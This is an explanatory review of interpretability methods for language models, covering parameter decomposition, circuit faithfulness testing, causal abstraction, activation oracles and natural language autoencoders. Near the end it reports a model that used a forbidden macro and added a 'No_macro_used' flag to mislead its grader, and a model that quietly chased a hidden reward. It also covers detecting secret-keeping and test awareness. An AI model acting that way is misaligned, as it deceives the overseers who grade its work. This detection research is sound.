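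The third requirement holds only against a short search. The researchers measured how far the predictions moved from the original's when a search tried to do as much damage as possible by removing unimportant components:

| Search steps | Difference from the original's predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8 on this measure. After 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than this uniform model, even though the search has removed only material that is unimportant according to the decomposition.

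This is a serious gap, but it's hard to say how serious. Complete robustness is too much to ask, because a long enough search can exploit harmless noise. The researchers suggest requiring enough robustness for the removals people would actually make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology. They don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model, but they expect much greater robustness to be achievable.

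### Components and transcoders compared

The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers with them at once. For the same number of active parts, the components raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This held for all three ways the researchers counted active parts.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers had trained the components to match the model's final predictions but the transcoders, as usual, to match each layer's output. So they trained new transcoders to match the final predictions. During training, some of these received the original model's activations as input, and others received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders.

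The new transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on such activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs included one another's errors. Those trained with the errors raised it by as little as 0.32 with the errors present, but by 1.6 to 2.2 without them. The components raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every case.

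The best transcoders therefore beat the components under matching conditions. But a faithful copy of a layer should work whether or not the other layers are copies, and these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. This is some of the most direct evidence that a substitute model can produce good outputs without computing them the way the original does. The evidence applies less to ordinary transcoders, which are trained on one layer at a time.

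Parameter decomposition does worse on consistency between training runs. If the components are the network's real mechanisms, one would hope to find the same ones in every run. The researchers repeated the training with different random starting values and matched each component to its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and untrained components score 0.01, the average similarity was 0.28 for whole components and about 0.5 for their reading and writing directions compared separately. The features of ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81, although that figure compares only single directions.

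The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If they are right, no single decomposition can be the only correct list of the network's mechanisms, even if it meets all four requirements.

### Six components or 150

Given "The princess lost", the small model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find out how, the researchers searched in two ways for the smallest set of components that still produced this prediction.

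First, they completely removed everything outside the set. Six components were enough, and they form two simple paths. Four of them carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost", through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the score of pronouns. With only these six, the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's.

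The second time, they also required the prediction to survive a search for damaging partial removals, and the set grew to 150 components. When they applied the same kind of search to the set of six, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With the set of 150, it was 0.443, compared with the original's 0.586.

The six components do describe part of what the original model does. Removing just the one that delivers the information about femaleness changes the model's top prediction to "his". But the six don't suppress the paths that would predict other words, and this suppression seems to be much of the model's computation on this sentence. The researchers traced the main paths through the set of 150 without trying to explain all of it.

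The sentence "The prince lost his crown" also gave six components. Those for gender respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with these six components, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default unless something contradicts them.

A second example shows how badly the simpler test can mislead. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the components that write the output of the second attention layer at that position lowers the probability to 0.015, so those components are important. But when researchers removed them along with everything outside the set they had found for this prediction, the probability stayed at about 1. Under an adversarial search, it fell to 0.021.

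*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that much of the work on circuits probably has this problem, because it looks for a small part of a network that can do a task while everything else is switched off. That part can produce the answer without being how the network normally gets it. The argument is strong, although the evidence comes from a few sentences and one small model.

Even the set of 150 is not a full explanation. The researchers connected its components with arrows showing how strongly each one influences another, as in a transcoder's attribution graph, but the arrows alone are not enough to calculate the model's output. An MLP layer still has 3,072 neurons between the components of its two matrices, and each neuron's response can depend on many components at once. A rough measurement suggests that most pairs of components interact little, but the researchers have not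 yet described how the rest combine.

### Rewriting a component by hand

Since the components are pieces of the real weights, changing one changes the model directly. The researchers tried this with a component in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

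They compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained matrix to the existing weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

The edit is encouraging because the researchers predicted its effect from their understanding of the component. But they call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked better once there was enough data.

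### Larger models

The decomposed model is more than a thousand times smaller than a model with 70 billion parameters, but decomposing it still took a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the causal importance function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model. Training processed about 13 billion tokens of text. The researchers expect larger models to need a larger importance function, and perhaps a longer adversarial search for each training step.

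The first outside test on larger models went badly. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. They repeated the test of finding the odd text out on the matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and the score was 0.20, the same as guessing. Pairs of components were also active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, where 1 means they are always active together.

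Cao and colleagues offer two explanations. A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't show which decomposition the model uses. The method also learns partly from changes in the final output, which gives only indirect information about a matrix in the middle of a deep network. Their own method links each component to a feature in a sparse dictionary of activations and switches the component on only when that feature is active. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output. On the Gemma matrix, it scored 0.62 with an overlap of just 0.03.

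The developers of a competing method made this comparison. They trained on 2 billion tokens, and adversarial decomposition needs careful tuning for every new model. Even so, adding their training signal to adversarial decomposition improved its results but did not close the gap, which suggests that the distant signal is only part of the problem.

Cao and colleagues reached this scale by giving up much of what distinguishes parameter decomposition. They don't require the components to add up to the real weights or to keep working when arbitrary components are removed, because both requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components only have to reproduce what a matrix does on typical activations, which is close to what a transcoder does for a layer. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach.

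*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports decomposing only two complete language models, the four-layer model and a two-layer model trained on simple stories. The decomposition matches the four-layer model exactly only when it includes every component and the remainder. With only the important components, about 205 at each position, the model predicts text roughly as well as it did after 12% of its training.

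## Testing whether an explanation matches the computation

One demanding test is to run a model on its explained parts alone and measure how much worse it predicts text. Researchers test most explanations only in easier ways. The easiest tests check only whether a label such as "legal text" predicts when its neuron or dictionary entry is active.

### Scoring a label

To score a label, researchers collect a set of inputs, record which of them activate the neuron, and have a person or a model judge which of them fit the label. They then measure how well the two lists agree. The choice of measure matters most for rare concepts. In a simulated example from Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, 10,000 inputs would divide like this:

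| | Concept absent | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 9,499 | 1 |
| Neuron active | 491 | 9 |

The label agrees with the neuron on 9,508 of 10,000 inputs, an accuracy of 95.1%. But the concept is present in only 9 of the 500 inputs that activate the neuron. A label for something that never occurs would have an accuracy of 95%, because the neuron is inactive on the other 9,500 inputs.

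Unfortunately, accuracy is also the measure that a sample estimates most reliably. Suppose researchers use n inputs to pick the best of K candidate labels. Yan and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every candidate is within

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and a δ of 5%, the margin is 2.3 percentage points, so the chosen label is at most 4.6 points worse than the best candidate. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it. Its margin also depends on how common the concept is. For a concept found in one input out of 1,000, the margin grows to 73 points, and the guarantee is useless.

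Yan and colleagues also repeat the choice of label on many resampled versions of the dataset. This gives a set of candidate labels with a known minimum probability of including the right one.

These guarantees apply only to inputs like those in the sample. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to a hospital's markings. If the two usually occur together in the sample, the wrong label will score well. Even a correct label doesn't explain what later layers do with the neuron's output.

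### Running a layer from its descriptions

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (January 2025) put labels to a much harder test by trying to run part of a language model from English descriptions.

The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, based on texts that activated it. Llama 3 8B then read each description with a new passage and predicted, from 0 to 10, how active the feature would be on the passage's last token. The researchers put these predictions into the transcoder in place of the real activations and ran the rest of Pythia as usual. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

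The raw predictions were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them to give each feature's predictions roughly the same distribution as its real activations. They then kept only the 32 strongest features.

Replacing the MLP with the transcoder raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on only 25% of the data. When the 32,768 descriptions supplied all the activations, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero raised the loss only slightly more. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

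The main problem was that the descriptions were too broad. When a feature was inactive, Llama correctly predicted this about 80% of the time, which would be respectable on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples. But 32,736 features are inactive at any given token, so a 20% error rate wrongly activates about 6,500 of them, when only 32 should be active. Even a 1% error rate would wrongly activate more than 300. Rescaling removed most of these false activations but also switched off many features that should have been active.

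The experiment covers a single layer of a small model, and a more capable model might predict better from the same descriptions. Paulo and Belrose did better than zeroing the layer when they rescaled the predictions using the true distribution of activations, and they expect a larger sample would have had a similar effect. Still, descriptions that looked good individually were far too imprecise to replace the layer.

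### What to put in place of a missing part

Researchers usually test a claim about how several parts work together by ablation, which means removing or replacing some of a network's activations and seeing what changes. If a circuit produces a certain behaviour, the behaviour should disappear when the circuit is removed and remain when everything else is removed.

Removing an activation really means putting another number in its place, and the choice of number can decide the result. Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half, and the next step subtracts 10 and squares the result:

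| Replacement | Component's output | Result of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 100 |
| Average over many inputs | 10 | 0 |
| Output for a random other input | 9 or 11 | 1 |

The first two replacements suggest that the component matters, and the last, called resampling, suggests that it doesn't. These results are compatible because the network needs the component to output one of its usual values but doesn't use the information about which one it is.

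The measured faithfulness of a well-known circuit depends heavily on how the test is run. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", OpenAI's GPT-2 predicts "Mary", and researchers identified a circuit of attention heads that seemed to be responsible. When they ran the circuit alone, it scored "Mary" above "John" by 87% of the full model's margin. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes, such as resampling instead of averaging, or removing single connections instead of whole attention heads. Some versions gave results above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

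A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Both sets of margins average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A good average can therefore hide a poor match on individual prompts, and on some real prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

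Miller and colleagues conclude that the values used to replace activations partly define the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that supplies it to GPT-2. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to include the mechanism that selects between the names. Both versions can be right, but a claim to have found "the circuit" is incomplete without the method used to test it.

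*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of removing a single attention head with the effect of removing other heads from the same layer, on data that wasn't used to choose the head. The model also needs to perform well enough beforehand for a drop in performance to be measurable.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed *Causal Scrubbing*, a more systematic test. It starts from a precise hypothesis and simultaneously makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct.

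Their example is a network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, don't matter. The test works backwards from the output. Here is one round, in which the first two inputs are Redwood's and the others are invented:

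1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
2. Choose another input for which D should also say yes, such as (8, 0, 4). For this input, A should say yes and B should say no.
3. Run A on an input that also has a first number greater than 3, with random second and third numbers, such as (4, 7, 9).
4. Run B on an input that has a second number of 3 or less, with random numbers elsewhere, such as (2, 1, 8).
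5. Run C on a completely random input.
6. Feed the three results into D.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output yes. But suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than the third. A now outputs no, because 4 is less than 9, and the network gives the wrong answer. Researchers repeat this test many times and compare the average performance with the original network's.

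Passing the test does not prove the hypothesis. Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing only checks whether a part groups inputs as the hypothesis predicts. "Greater than 3" and "3 or less" create the same two groups, so the test can't distinguish which one the part computes. The score is also an average, whereas compact proofs and the adversarial removals used in parameter decomposition address the worst case.

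Even so, few explanations of language models pass. OpenAI researchers trained small models to have simple circuits, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that even these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The researchers instead used a much easier test, replacing activations with averages. They argue that the unnatural activations this produces should hurt a model's performance far more often than they help it, so the test is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is.

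### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should have no effect. A stricter approach also makes changes that should have a particular effect, and checks that they do. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network correctly if there is a mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that

τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

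for every change in some agreed set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of three such tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from psychology. A person sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. One possible algorithm compares the objects in the first pair and stores the result as B₁, does the same for the second pair and stores the result as B₂, then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

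To test whether a network works like this, researchers use interchange interventions, which set part of the network to the value it would have on another input. Suppose the first input is two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face. B₁ is "same" and B₂ is "different", so the answer is no. The second input ends with two smiling faces, so its B₂ is "same". If we put this value of B₂ into the algorithm's run on the first input, the answer changes to yes. Researchers then run the network on the first input, replacing only the activations thought to store B₂ with those from the second input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

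B₁ is easy to find in a small network built by hand, where two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and both are zero exactly when the first two inputs match. Trained networks usually spread such a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of neurons in a network trained on this task, but found a match after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search finds suitable rotations by training them to make the swaps work.

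None of this requires an explanation to be short or informative. In their 2026 framework, called compositional interpretability, Gauderis and colleagues add both demands. First, the descriptions of the parts have to combine into a description of the whole, and each must contain enough detail for somebody to rebuild the part:

distance(part, part rebuilt from its description) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable error. "A mathematical function" is a true description of every part of a network, but nobody could rebuild anything from it. "The absolute value of x" is enough to rebuild ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) exactly. Second, the best explanation is the shortest one that meets this standard.

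The length of an explanation depends partly on what its reader already knows, so Gauderis and colleagues instead use a limit they can calculate from the structure of the rewritten network. Researchers also choose the acceptable error and the data used to measure it. But it is still practical to require that an explanation be enough to rebuild the computation. Paulo and Belrose's experiment came close to testing this directly, and the descriptions failed.

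### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. When both inputs are 1, both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail. The two algorithms are therefore conflicting explanations of what happens inside the network.

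Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical operations. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as networks grew. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

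Lenient testing may explain some of this abundance. Méloux and colleagues tested a circuit by removing everything else, and six components were enough to pass that kind of test on "The princess lost". They suggest requiring researchers to account for the parts they leave out. Preferring simpler explanations does not always settle the choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which the two shortest explanations are mirror images of each other, so no reasonable preference for simplicity could choose between them.

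It's unclear how far the result carries over to language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. If that pattern is typical, many circuits that look like rival explanations are different samples of the same mechanism.

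Other studies at least partly disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found circuits for the same task that overlapped very little but all passed the usual tests, though it still regards them as meaningful descriptions of competing mechanisms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

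Science often uses several explanations of the same thing, which is reasonable when they differ in their level of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition, since different purposes may call for different ones. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, and these still contradicted each other.

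Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model. That standard isn't necessarily easier to meet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

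### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction has a deeper problem if researchers can use any mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that some mapping will then perfectly match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, and the network and the algorithm solve the same task.

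The mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Because a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can identify which input produced an activation. It can then calculate what the algorithm would output after a swap and write back an activation that makes the later layers give that answer.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia models and tested them on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on untrained models with random weights, so a model can get a perfect score for implementing an algorithm even when it can't do the task.

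Geiger and colleagues largely accept the theorem. They say the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each mapping gives a way to control the output. But they deny that every such implementation is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs, and a mapping that has little to do with how the network works probably won't. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. When they tested a mapping on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low.

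Another solution is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, as one would expect from a meaningful test. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason for preferring linear mappings, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable researchers were looking for. A test that restricts the mappings too much could miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model.

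*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that researchers must limit which mappings they allow. Testing on new kinds of input seems the most useful additional check, because researchers don't need to know in advance how the network stores information. It doesn't show whether the explanation still matches the computation on inputs unlike any in the test.

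### Scores of zero

For large language models, choosing between several perfect explanations is still a mostly hypothetical problem. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise.

Gao has two kinds of metric in mind, both of which require that the model not get worse. For features, researchers would have to replace the model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations. For circuits, they would have to apply causal scrubbing or something stricter. On a metric of the first kind, where deleting the layer scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1, Paulo and Belrose's descriptions scored only slightly above 0.

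Gao does not think these scores make the goal hopeless. Researchers can use weaker metrics for now and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. Gao sees the obstacle as partly social, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive in a paper than an earlier circuit that passed an easier one.

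## Training language models to describe activations in words

Paulo and Belrose needed 32,768 written descriptions to cover a single layer, and most were too broad to be very useful. Some newer methods don't use a dictionary of features. They give one activation to a language model, which describes it in plain English. Anybody can read the description, but it doesn't show how the network computes anything. Anthropic already uses one such method to examine new models before releasing them.

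### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest methods for describing activations in words, such as Patchscopes (2024), need no training. Researchers write a prompt that asks for a description, replace one token's vector with the activation, and have the same model continue the text. This works only to some extent, because the model's training never included activations from a middle layer in place of a token's vector.

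In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they called *LatentQA*. Training data are hard to get because nobody knows everything a given activation contains. Pan and colleagues used artificial conversations in which a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The system prompt supplies the answer to a question about an activation from that conversation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The model being trained receives only the activation and the question.

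Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and learns from three kinds of data:

- Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts.
- Yes/no questions based on seven existing datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"
- Passages of ordinary text, where the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

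The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as much of it as they like. Training used about a million examples in total. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

The oracle receives an activation v by addition, after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, and ‖h‖ is its length. If h has length 5 and v has length 200, v is scaled down to length 5 before the addition. The oracle can therefore handle vectors of very different lengths, including the difference between two activations.

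Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the ordinary Gemma model, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where models followed hidden instructions they had been trained not to reveal, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Methods that used only the model's text did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

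A question can give away a plausible answer, so an oracle asked whether a model takes a user to be Russian might just guess. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also found many answers too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve oracles with a better set of conversations and with activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unlabelled training task.

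### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) partly solve this in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by splitting the work between two models. An encoder reduces each activation to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer.

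The encoder works like that of a TopK sparse autoencoder, keeping the 16 strongest of its 32,768 learned directions. But it learns these directions by helping the decoder predict text, rather than by reconstructing activations. Huang and colleagues took 48-token passages from the web and gave the first 32 tokens of each to Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder read the activations at the middle 16 tokens, and the decoder used the resulting concepts to predict the last 16.

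After 72 million tokens of this training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. They then tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of the training questions. The decoder did about as well as one that could read the full activations. When they used an ordinary SAE as the encoder, the results were poor.

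The list of concepts can be used to check the decoder's answers. When Llama refused a harmful request, it typically gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder's answer was legal liability. The researchers found that concepts labelled as liability were active on the list. This is useful evidence, though those concepts may not have caused the refusal.

The lists can also be puzzling. In one case where Llama assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and another for the name "Luis". A separate automatic procedure produced those labels, and it may have missed what the two concepts have in common. Restricting the decoder to the list made its answers less accurate on some harder tasks.

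### There and back again

With all these systems, somebody has to think of the right question. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write a description without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA consists of two models, both based on the model under study, which itself stays unchanged:

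- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned linear step that turns its own last activation into the answer.

The idea is that a description from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the same information. If h is an activation and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of the description z, the loss is

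L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations, each rescaled to length 1. To make this figure easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is (0.8, 0.2) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, while the reconstruction's is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If these errors were typical, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8.

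Chalnev independently built a very similar system. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports that the system's early outputs were often plausible but very lossy, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed such a design in 2023, under the name "Consistency Lens".

### Learning to write descriptions

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model, and an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that stops at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted in its summary that the name "Joseon" needs completing. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation at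 the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so these summaries are informed guesses about what the activation contains. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through the rest of training.

In the main stage, the two models train together on new activations, without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict each activation from the verbalizer's description of it.

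Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward is the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error. For open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares their rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, their rewards are 2.53, 1.83 and 1.14. The average is 1.83, so training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely.

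The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers' text became garbled while the FVE went up. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the FVE would stay the same if the verbalizer consistently changed what its words meant and the reconstructor changed them back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices depart from those of its warm-start version. This keeps the text fluent, although its quality still declines during training.

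The FVE rose by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs the researchers studied. The warm start therefore accounts for roughly half of the final FVE. Descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers could work out in advance what an activation should contain, but some gains were small. Accuracy on one set of classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%.

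### From Russian answers to faulty data

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to one of these conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian, well before the model wrote any. The prompt included the word "vodka", but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

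The researchers found the same pattern in four more conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language of the upcoming answer and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

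This is one of the best results for NLAs, because the faulty data exist independently of what the verbalizer wrote. But it doesn't show that investigators needed an NLA to find the faulty data, since nobody ran the same investigation without one.

Other uses involve reasoning that a model doesn't write down. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that audits before a model's release now commonly use NLAs, including to look for signs that the model suspects it is being tested.

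Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions contain information that a model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked it to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the age of bloggers, and the period of old books. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions, the model answered more accurately from a few NLA descriptions than from the text itself.

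### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor also lets researchers edit an activation by editing its description. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues earlier found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

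To test whether the model uses this information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The researchers took the difference Δ between the two and added it to the real activation at that one position:

h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly half, and some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

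A more direct edit, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. The NLA for Opus may therefore read the wrong layer for this purpose, or its reconstruction may lose too much information.

The rhyme experiment also doesn't show whether the edit changed a plan or just made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, which addresses this, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after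 a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't name a particular answer, so this result is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

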